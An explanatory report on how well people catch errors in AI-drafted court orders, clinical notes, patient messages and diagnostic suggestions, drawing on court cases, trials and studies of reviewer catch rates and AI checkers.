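Wingate's order temporarily blocked a Mississippi law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*, describes the errors an appeals court later found. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that it doesn't contain, and cited declarations from four people who may not exist. Anyone who compared the order with the complaint and the law would have seen most of these errors within minutes.

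Both judges said that their chambers had docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. Their letters, dated a day apart, use almost the same words, perhaps because both went through the same office. Neither explained how a draft came to be docketed or said whether he had read it first. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that Wingate signed his draft. A filing mistake would explain why the later checks never happened, but not what Wingate was relying on when he signed.

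People also make such mistakes without AI. In a footnote, Grassley's letter to Neals mistakenly names Wingate, instead of Neals, as the judge in the CorMedix case. Grassley also complained that the replacement opinion didn't mention the withdrawn one, but it did so in a footnote, which Neals quoted in his reply.

### A correction with an invented case in it

Wingate replaced his order the day after the state's lawyers listed its errors. According to Robinson, the corrected version still cited a nonexistent decision of the Fourth Circuit appeals court. The news site Mississippi Today questioned that citation the same month. In his October letter, Wingate (2025) discussed the errors the state had reported but not this one. His chambers had apparently fixed the reported errors without checking the rest of the order, although so many inventions warranted a full check.

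Wingate also removed the original order from public view, so that nobody would cite it, and refused the state's request to restore it. The appeals judges could examine it only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion. Without that copy, the public record would have contained a corrected order and little sign of how bad the first one was.

On 22 October 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate had issued in August 2025 and ordered the case moved to another judge. The teachers, students and parents who had sued lost their protection from the law, although the false material came from Wingate's court. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) reports that the law could take effect within weeks unless the plaintiffs obtain a rehearing. The appeals court based its ruling partly on the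 AI errors, but it also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* describes an appeals judge asking whether the court could be confident that made-up citations hadn't swayed the decision. Wingate had written that the mistakes didn't affect his core legal reasoning. That may be true, but it is hard to prove afterwards because the same draft contained both the reasoning and the made-up citations. A short note of his conclusions, written before he saw the draft, would have been better evidence.

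### What the new rules would catch

Neals had already banned AI in his chambers, but had only told staff verbally. Putting the ban in writing removes one excuse. However, the intern had also broken the law school's strict policy, so a clearer rule might not have helped. A ban also gives anyone who breaks it a reason to hide their AI use, so the reviewer doesn't know that the draft needs extra care. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports criticism from other judges and law professors, who think courts would gain more by embracing the technology.

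The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal courts eight days after the two withdrawals. The guidance allows AI but recommends that users independently verify everything it produces, and it warns against handing decisions to AI. This seems more realistic than a ban because, as Neals noted, ordinary legal research tools now have AI built in. But it depends on somebody doing the verification, which both chambers had failed to do.

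Wingate's printing rule is cruder and probably better. Nobody can print a case that doesn't exist, so a clerk who tries will discover the problem. The printed cases also go to the judge with the final draft, so the judge can see if this step was skipped. But printing cases would not have exposed the 11 extra plaintiffs or the four false phrases. To catch those, the second clerk has to check the draft against the complaint and the law, and Wingate doesn't say in his letter that this is part of the job.

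### Orders that one side's lawyer writes

US trial judges often ask a lawyer for one side, usually the winner, to draft the order. This saves time, and it is reasonable if the judge has already decided the case and reads the draft closely. Otherwise, one side's unchecked argument can become the court's ruling.

In the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam*, Sufyan Esaam obtained a divorce after notifying his wife, Nimat Shahid, only through a published notice. She asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused, in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Watkins (2025), writing for the Georgia Court of Appeals, noted that Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, appeared to have prepared the order. She had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing, so the fake citations probably carried over from that filing into her draft order, which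 the judge then signed.

Shahid pointed out the fake cases when she appealed. Lynch didn't address this, and 11 of the 15 citations in her own appeal brief were also fictitious or irrelevant. The appeals court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the maximum. The court suspected AI use but made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order.

Shahid could easily have lost her appeal because there was no transcript of the trial court hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. She overcame that presumption because both cases cited in the order did not exist. Her task would have been harder if the order had misdescribed two real cases instead.

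The same thing happened in a Georgia murder case about ten weeks later. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence, had asked for a new trial. The trial court refused in an order "largely prepared" by the prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, according to Land (2026) in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*. Nine citations in that order were invented or didn't support the point, according to the text of the Georgia Supreme Court's decision on FindLaw. When the chief justice asked Leslie about them in March 2026, she said that they had not been in the order she prepared and that somebody had revised it later. But the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that the trial judge signed her draft with the false citations in it.

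Leslie later admitted that she had used AI for both her briefs and the draft order. The court suspended her from practising before it for six months and cancelled the order. According to Notice Registry, a service that tracks court filings, it also told the trial court to write the replacement itself instead of leaving it to a lawyer. Writing the order takes a busy judge some hours, but it makes the judge think about the reasons for keeping someone in prison. Checking the citations in Leslie's draft would have removed the fake cases without requiring the judge to think about those reasons.

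### Why two signatures can be worth one

If several reviewers with catch rates *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on work independently, the share of errors that gets past all of them is

(1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂) × …

Two independent reviewers who each catch half of the errors therefore let 25% through. If the second assumes that the first has checked and reads nothing, 50% get through. In every row of this table, the file shows two signatures:

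| What the two signers do | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Both check independently | 25% |
| Both check, but tend to miss the same errors | 41% |
| The first checks, the second trusts the first | 50% |
| Each trusts the other | 100% |

The 41% comes from an example in which half of the errors are easy to catch, such as invented cases, and half are hard, such as misdescribed real ones. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of the easy errors and 10% of the hard ones, which is half overall. Two reviewers together miss 1% of the easy errors and 81% of the hard ones, which averages 41%. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind lowers the share missed to about 36%, compared with 12.5% if all three were independent.

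As in *Withers*, each signer can have a reason to trust another. A trial judge expects lawyers to check their citations because it is their duty, and a lawyer drafting an order may expect the judge to read it closely.

The problem in Neals's and Wingate's chambers was different. By the judges' account, the drafts skipped every check. Suppose a court has three independent checks that each catch half of the errors, but 2% of drafts skip all three. About 14% of errors get through. Doubling the number of checks to six reduces this to 3.5%, and more than half of those errors are in the drafts that nobody checked. Adding more checks cannot bring the total below 2%. Both judges responded by strengthening review, which helps only if drafts go through it. A docketing system that rejects any order without a record of completed checks would address the problem more directly, although staff could still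 tick the boxes without reading the draft.

### An assistant that points to the evidence

In all of these cases, someone outside the trial court eventually noticed the errors. That is much less likely with a default judgment, which a court grants because the defendant hasn't responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) examines debt collection suits at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where defendants respond to only 6% of them. Court lawyers spend an average of four minutes checking each request for a default judgment against more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, which leaves less than five seconds a page.

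This human review, done without the researchers' AI tool, was poor. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. In another check, six of 92 randomly chosen requests had defects that serious, and the court had granted all six.

The researchers built an assistant that answers narrow questions about each file, such as whether the lender sued in time. It retrieves the pages that seem most relevant, and a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out quotations and tables. The software then searches for each of these in the original documents and discards any it can't find. The model uses what remains to recommend "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the passages. A similar search would have removed the four false phrases from Wingate's order, because they aren't in the Mississippi law.

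To test the assistant, the researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without its help. Both groups had the complete files, the same checklist of requirements and up to ten minutes per case. The researchers compared 204 reviews from each group with answers based on the majority view of three trained annotators.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, at roughly 94% compared with 88%, which nearly halved their mistakes. They were also 26% faster, taking about 37 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Accuracy improved most on questions that required searching many pages for one fact, such as the date of the last payment or the balance owed.

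The student reviewing a case still had to decide whether the evidence met the legal requirement. To confirm that a lender sued in time, for example, the student had to check that the complaint gave a date for the last payment, that a sworn declaration supported that date, and that the lender had filed within four years. The assistant made those passages faster to find. It helped less when something was missing, because no quotation can prove that a document isn't in the file. It also retrieved only four or ten pages per question, so a student who read nothing else could miss a contradiction elsewhere.

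Much of the improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid claims. By Worledge and colleagues' figures, students without the assistant caught about 67 of 89 defects, and students with it caught about 75. Six of the eight additional catches involved one requirement, that the lender must not request more than it originally claimed. Of the 11 defects serious enough to stop a case, students with the assistant caught nine and those without it caught eight. The evidence that the assistant made reviewers more accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped them catch the worst errors.

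Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a question that students without the assistant had answered correctly. The assistant alone would have scored about 93%, and adding a person raised that by roughly one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. This is a serious argument for removing the reviewer where the review would be four hurried minutes, but across tens of thousands of requests a year, one point would amount to hundreds of decisions, and many of the people affected can't afford a lawyer.

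The students were new to the work, unlike court staff, but had more than twice as long per case. Both groups may also have benefited from the checklist, which isn't part of the court's standard procedure. These advantages made the unassisted students a stronger comparison group than the real court, so the assistant might help court staff more. However, the session lasted four hours, including training, which is too short to show whether people stop opening the links after months of mostly correct recommendations. The researchers plan a year-long study with the Los Angeles court that could test this.

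## Clinical notes, discharge summaries and patient messages drafted by AI

Opposing lawyers have a motive to look for mistakes in a court brief, even if they don't always look, but nobody has that motive with a discharge summary. The family doctor who receives it didn't see the hospital care, and the patient may not understand it. Doctors also copy from earlier notes, so an error can stay in a patient's record for years.

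Doctors use AI to write up consultations, summarise hospital stays and answer patients' messages. For consultations they use an AI scribe, software that listens to the conversation and drafts the note. Software for summaries and messages usually works from the patient's record.

### What doctors caught in a children's emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint posted in October 2026, reports a randomised trial of how well doctors check such drafts. Researchers at a paediatric emergency department randomised 153 children who were about to go home. Doctors either assembled a child's discharge document from standard templates or edited a draft from a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 children, 59 with conventional documents and 58 with AI drafts.

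Doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts. The model had added 22 statements that the record didn't support, and doctors removed 18 of them. It had also expanded 22 abbreviations wrongly, and doctors corrected only 6. With so few errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 61% to 93% for the additions and from 13% to 48% for the abbreviations. Those ranges don't overlap, so doctors probably do catch unsupported additions more often than wrongly expanded abbreviations.

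Medical shorthand is often ambiguous. "PE" can mean a physical examination or a pulmonary embolism, which is a blood clot in the lung. These doctors presumably remembered the child, so a symptom that nobody had mentioned would have surprised them, whereas a stranger would struggle to spot an unsupported statement in a draft. A wrong expansion of shorthand is less surprising because it is a real medical term in a place where the doctor expects one. A doctor who knows what the shorthand meant may read the intended phrase instead of the printed one and leave the error for the next doctor, who has only the printed phrase.

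Doctors fixed 24 of these 44 errors and left 20, about one for every three AI-drafted records. Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the final records for physicians as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but 58 records are too few to rule out serious errors, which could occur in as many as 5% of records and still not appear in a sample of that size. The trial also didn't follow the children's health after discharge.

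The trial mainly tested whether families would understand the AI-assisted documents better, and they didn't. The difference in understanding was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports better results from two experiments with a letter that GPT-4 wrote to be accessible. Among adults online, the median comprehension score was 4 for the GPT-4 letter and 2 for the conventional one. Among medical and nursing students, the scores were 4 and 3. Unlike the families in the trial, these readers had not just brought a sick child home from hospital, which may matter. Asking AI for a clear letter, instead of having it fill in the usual document, probably also helps.

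### Why the number of edits doesn't measure safety

Hospitals can count edits automatically if the software keeps both the draft and the signed version, but the count doesn't show whether doctors corrected the errors. In the paediatric trial, doctors changed 83% of the drafts, yet 16 of the 22 wrong expansions remained. A manager who saw only the edit count might conclude that the doctors were reviewing carefully.

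An edit can correct an error, polish a sentence or introduce a new mistake. A low number of edits is also ambiguous, because doctors make few edits both when the drafts are good and when they aren't reading them.

Suppose the hospital switched to a model that made no unsupported additions but expanded the same 22 abbreviations wrongly. Doctors would make 18 fewer corrections and so appear less diligent, and their overall catch rate would fall from 55% to 27%. But the number of errors left in the records, which is what matters to patients, would also fall, from 20 to 16. If the hospital kept the original model and doctors reworded every draft in their own style, the number of edits would rise, but all 20 errors could remain.

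Yesil recommends that hospitals compare the unedited drafts with the final records. This is a good start, but it shows only what doctors changed. To find errors that doctors left uncorrected, an auditor has to compare the final records with their sources, at least for a random sample of patients.

### Four wrong replies to patients

The catch rate of a quarter to a third given earlier for AI-drafted patient messages comes from a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington and showed each of them 18 patient messages with draft replies to edit and "send". Four of the drafts contained a significant error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

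- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition that a patient's symptoms might mean a blood clot
- a generic answer about stomach viruses for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Each of these errors got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The average doctor missed two-thirds of the errors. Only one doctor fixed all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

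Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. That is at most nine doctors per draft, so at least four others edited each draft but left the error in. Anyone who judged the reviews by counting edits would have mistaken those four for careful reviewers.

Only five doctors (25%) flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and no more than 35% caught any single error. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

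The experiment included only twenty doctors, and they may have taken less care than usual because the patients were fictitious. All of them worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis unaided. A doctor who reads a draft that mentions a stomach virus before forming a view may stop looking for anything worse, much as a wrong suggestion from diagnostic software can mislead. The test was easier than real work in one respect, because more than a fifth of the drafts contained a significant error and the doctors had only 18 to read.

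In the survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors still called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% thought them safe to use. A hospital that relied on its doctors' opinion of the software would have concluded that there was no problem.

### How often AI scribes get the note wrong

The number of errors that reach patients also depends on how many the drafts contain. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and examined the 565 resulting notes. They took 57 consultations from recordings of UK doctors with actors as patients and 45 from a collection of US outpatient visits, and wrote the other 40.

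An AI model read every note in twelve passes, looking for one known type of error in each of the first eleven and for any other errors in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the full transcript, under instructions to reject the finding if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, which amount to roughly 265 distinct errors because different passes often found the same one. The findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

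Clinicians then checked samples of the findings. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. However, the researchers had mixed in 13 findings that the AI panel had rejected, and the clinicians accepted all of those too. The samples can't show whether the panel had rejected genuine errors or clinicians tend to agree with whatever somebody has flagged. If the second explanation is right, the check on the census has the same weakness as the review of an AI draft.

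When Fox and colleagues gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, it confirmed 79.0% of a sample of findings instead of 9.3%. The share of sampled notes counted as containing an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A hospital therefore learns little from comparing two products' error rates unless both were measured in the same way.

Some of the errors are hard to excuse by any standard. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note still described the patient's rash under the examination heading. Another note recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain, although the answer to the allergy question was inaudible. That could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a suspected heart attack. Other errors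 included recording Cetraben, a skin cream, as cetirizine, an antihistamine, and listing a heart tracing as done when the patient still had to book it.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic might have supplied names and dates. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The overall share also depends on the mix of consultations, since it was 43.4% for the UK recordings and 13.5% for one of the sets the researchers wrote.

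No clinician has seen these drafts yet. If clinicians caught a third of the errors, roughly as in Biro's experiment, and each faulty note contained one error, about 209 of every 1,000 signed notes would still contain an error. This estimate is only rough because the notes differ from the patient messages.

Earlier tests of AI summaries also found many errors but little serious harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and omissions in 47%. Reviewers gave the errors an average harm score of 0.57 out of 7. The 31% in the census does not show an improvement on these error rates, because the tasks and standards differed.

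Doctors' own notes are imperfect too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the team behind the census, compared 98 clinician-written notes with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in the UK collection and 7.1 in the US one. This was a harsh test, since a good note leaves out a lot on purpose. Direct comparisons still tend to favour people. Fox and colleagues cite one by Reddy and colleagues in which 30 raters, who didn't know the source of each note, scored eleven AI scribes below human note-takers on every measure of quality. They also cite a scribe vendor's own comparison, which found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes.

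### Finding what is missing

The largest group of errors in the census involved allergies and medication. Many of these were omissions, which are hard for a reviewer to spot because nothing in the note shows that something is missing. The only thorough method is to go through the conversation and check whether the note includes each important fact, which can take as long as writing the note.

This suggests that people should miss omissions more often than other errors, but the doctors in Biro's experiment didn't. One reason may be that each patient's message was short and in front of them, whereas a scribe's note draws on an entire consultation. The doctors also caught so few errors of every kind that their catch rate for omissions could not have been much lower.

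An obvious proposal is to have a second AI, which won't get bored, compare each note with the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests this. The researchers took notes they had checked against the transcript, removed one fact from each of 293 copies, and added or altered something in another 202. They then asked eight versions of an AI judge (a language model that evaluates another model's output) to assess the flawed and clean notes.

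When a note contained added or altered content, the judges rated it below the error-free version 79% to 94% of the time, counting each tie as half. For omissions, the figure was only 50% to 63%, and chance would give 50%. The team also tested the judge it uses in its own commercial evaluations, and it scored 52% on omissions. Researchers don't usually publish such weak results about their own product, which makes the finding more credible.

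A hospital has only one version of each note, with no clean twin for comparison. The judge must therefore flag the flawed notes without flagging too many good ones:

| What the AI did | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Answered yes or no on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Scored accuracy and completeness eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
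| Listed the facts, then checked each separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Listed and checked the facts in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

A model asked "is anything missing?" has no text to verify. Fu and colleagues had already observed the same weakness outside medicine. They suggested that attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate one piece of text to another, cannot focus on text that is absent. In the last two rows of the table, the model instead lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether each one appears in the note, so it has specific facts to look for.

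The improvement is real but modest. In the census, 15.4% of notes contained a verified omission, or 154 in every 1,000. At the rates in the last row, the software would flag 57 of these and miss 97. It would also flag 52 notes with nothing missing, so almost half of its warnings would be false, and clinicians might soon learn to ignore them. It could perform differently on real scribe notes, because the researchers found that the thresholds from their test didn't carry over. Both methods also failed when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note, such as a finding left out of the examination section but kept in the conclusion.

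Stronger models may do better. The researchers did not let the basic judges reason, to match what companies are willing to spend on such checks. When they ran one of the judges on another developer's model, it flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and less than 4% of the clean ones, even without a list of facts.

AI is already much better at checking what a note contains than at finding what it omits. Fox and colleagues cite a test on summaries of hospital stays in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements. Such a checker might have caught many of the wrong expansions that doctors missed in the paediatric trial, unless it misread the shorthand in the same way. The clinician could then concentrate on omissions, for example by listing the few facts that the note must contain before opening the draft. This version of the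 fact-list method uses what the clinician remembers, but it would need its own trial.

### What clinicians do with the drafts

In live use, clinicians do not use most AI-drafted replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports 19.4%, based on the computer logs of 75 clinicians in New York.

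Clinicians also rarely send a draft as it stands. In the pilot with 17.5% use, by Afshar and colleagues, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In Biro's experiment, by contrast, more than a third of the doctors sent faulty replies untouched. The tasks differed, because Biro's doctors had to review every draft, while clinicians in the pilots could ignore a draft and write their own reply. Choosing whether to use a draft is a form of review, and a fairly demanding one if clinicians reject four out of five.

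Use of the drafts may not stay low. In Afshar's pilot it had doubled to 35.8% by a later follow-up, although nurses had joined by then. Clinicians probably reject the drafts that look wrong and keep the ones that look right, which they are most likely to trust. A fluent draft can still be dangerous. Hu and colleagues cite a test on 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

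There is less evidence on what clinicians change and why. In a pilot by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance. Some thought the drafts were too nice and suggested appointments too readily. Clinicians in a pilot by Garcia and colleagues complained about tone, relevance and accuracy. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it, and that the drafts were generally longer than their own replies.

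Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer correcting an AI reply than writing one themselves. Sarah Preum, who co-led the work, said that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one". In New York, the software drafted replies to the 80% of messages clinicians never answered, which gave them more text to read for no benefit.

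Drafts of discharge summaries seem more useful, perhaps because they mostly collect facts already in the record. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) describes a study of 384 discharges in which physicians used AI text in 57% of their final notes. Missing details were the main concern. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, which probably describes the same project, reports some omissions and inaccuracies but only rare hallucinations. Physicians in that project received a new draft every day and could edit or ignore it.

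### Exhaustion, time and quality

The most consistent benefit is that clinicians feel less exhausted. In Garcia's pilot, they reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, although they spent as much time as before reading and writing messages. The physicians in the study of 384 discharges also reported less burnout. The best evidence on scribes comes from a randomised trial by Lukac and colleagues, which compared two AI scribes with doctors' usual way of writing notes. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports that both scribes improved some measures of burnout, their effects on time were mixed, and both produced clinically significant inaccuracies. The doctors used the scribes in more than 48,000 visits, but Fox and colleagues note that the trial surveyed doctors about errors instead of auditing the notes. It could therefore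 count only errors that the doctors noticed.

Doctors feel better using AI drafts even without saving time, probably because correcting a page is less tiring than filling an empty one. Burnout harms patients as well as doctors, so this relief is a good reason to use the software. But part of it may come from no longer having to decide what matters about the patient, and a burnout survey can't distinguish that from relief at typing less.

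The time savings vary with the document. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply at NYU, which the work of reviewing drafts might cancel out. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, by Song, Park and colleagues, reports a larger saving at a Korean hospital, where emergency physicians took 32 seconds per note with AI and 69.5 seconds without it. Half a minute is very little time to compare a note with a patient's record, although the notes were evidently short.

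*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) measured both time and quality. The researchers randomly assigned eye doctors at a hospital in Kyoto to write discharge documents for six fictional patients, either from scratch or by editing AI drafts, and 17 doctors finished. Discharge summaries took roughly seven and a half minutes from scratch, and AI drafts saved about a minute. Doctors using drafts were almost a minute slower on referral letters, which took under three minutes from scratch. Neither difference was statistically significant. The doctors always wrote the referral letter straight after the same patient's summary, so they already knew the case, and reading a new draft may have taken longer than writing the letter.

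Specialists then rated the quality of each document without knowing how it had been produced. The edited drafts scored higher than the documents written without AI on most measures, and the unedited drafts came last. This is good evidence that both the AI draft and the human review improved the documents, though the hospital's department had helped to develop the software, and the model it used was a small one from early 2025.

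Better drafts leave less for a reviewer to improve. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that rushed doctors routinely wrote incomplete summaries and that AI drafts reduced the risks to patients. In the Korean study, raters scored the doctors' edited notes slightly below the raw drafts for completeness and correctness. This result doesn't show that hospitals can safely stop editing, because an average quality score hardly changes if one note in a thousand contains a dangerous dose. Having a doctor correct that dose may be worthwhile even if editing makes the other 999 notes slightly worse.

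## Doctors given wrong diagnostic suggestions

A doctor can check a discharge summary against the patient's record, but no record contains the answer to a diagnostic question. When AI suggests a diagnosis, the doctor has to compare it with their own judgement, and reading the suggestion may already have changed that judgement.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial to measure the effect of wrong suggestions and published it in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes each to diagnose six short written cases. The physicians could consult ready-made suggestions from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources, or ignore both. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the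 output critically.

Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the suggestions as ChatGPT wrote them. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

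For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, picked the most likely and proposed next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which suggestions. The group with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and the group whose suggestions included errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the choice of most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

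These averages understate the effect of a single wrong suggestion, because half of the suggestions in the affected group were sound. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, a loss of 14 points across all six means an average loss of 28 points on the three flawed ones. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. Scores also varied more in the group with errors, as one would expect if some physicians followed the bad advice and others rejected it.

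### Wrong advice compared with right advice

No group in the trial worked without AI, so the 14 points are the difference between physicians given partly wrong advice and those given correct advice. They don't show that the physicians would have done better with no advice. Even Qazi (2026) gets the comparison wrong in *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, a talk notice that describes the drop as "relative to unassisted physicians".

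Suppose right advice raises an unaided doctor's score by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *h* points. The trial estimates *g* + *h*, at about 28 points per flawed case, but neither quantity separately. If a share *q* of the AI's suggestions is wrong, using it changes the average score by

(1 − *q*) × *g* − *q* × *h*

which is positive as long as *q* is below *g* / (*g* + *h*). If *g* is 20 and *h* is 8, the AI helps on average until 71% of its suggestions are wrong. If *g* is 5 and *h* is 23, it does harm once more than 18% are wrong. Both pairs fit the trial equally well.

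An earlier trial from the same group did include doctors without AI. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians with AI scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted gain of 27.5 points. If correct advice helped as much in the later trial, *h* would be close to zero, and wrong advice would only have lowered physicians' scores to what they would have been without AI. This is weak evidence, because the two trials involved different doctors and 42.6% is a very low starting point.

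Other studies suggest that wrong advice itself does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made accuracy significantly lower than it was without AI. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of ten studies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a steep fall in performance among radiologists reading mammograms.

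*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between thirteen family doctors in Spain and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some of them. The researchers could therefore count how often doctors made the same mistakes as the AI without seeing its suggestions, and so separate the AI's influence from mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

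When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. More than two-thirds of the matches among doctors who saw the suggestion might therefore have been ordinary error rather than deference, since doctors often misdiagnose the same cases that the software does. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, and a study of 13 doctors is too small to show whether the true difference is zero or twice as large. The assistant helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the doctors' three answers included the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. The study's listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

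The trial's suggestions were also wrong half the time, far more often than doctors would tolerate in real software. If 5% of suggestions were wrong and each caused a 28-point loss, the average loss compared with perfect advice would be 1.4 points. But doctors would probably catch a smaller share of such rare errors, so the trial may overstate the average loss in daily use and still understate the harm from each wrong suggestion.

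The vignettes also make mistakes harder to catch in one way and easier in another. A physician reading a vignette can't examine the patient again, phone a colleague or notice a week later that the treatment isn't working, all of which give doctors in practice another chance to discover a mistake. But the physicians had about twelve undisturbed minutes per case, which is rare in many clinics.

### Why choice and training did not protect them

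Physicians didn't have to look at ChatGPT's suggestions, but this gave them little protection because they had to read a suggestion to judge it. Those given flawed advice consulted ChatGPT about as often as the other group, so they evidently didn't learn to avoid it. Doctors are also likely to want advice when they are unsure of the diagnosis, and then they have little basis for rejecting what ChatGPT suggests.

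The training taught physicians that language models make mistakes, but not which of the six suggestions in front of them contained one. They needed to know the disease in question to recognize a mistake. Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how untrained physicians would have done. The course may well have reduced the damage, but it may also have given physicians more confidence in the tool. The earlier trial suggests this confidence would be largely justified, which makes the tool's errors harder to guard against.

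Clinicians can doubt a suggestion and still accept it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in wrong recommendations than in right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Rejecting a diagnosis takes more work than accepting it, because the clinician must then find a better one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

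Specialists working in their own field may be more resistant to AI advice. The nurse study contrasts its results with those of Küper and colleagues, who found that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI when they classified images. This is apparently the same study in which wrong advice made accuracy worse than it was without AI, so relying mostly on their own judgment did not fully protect the dermatologists.

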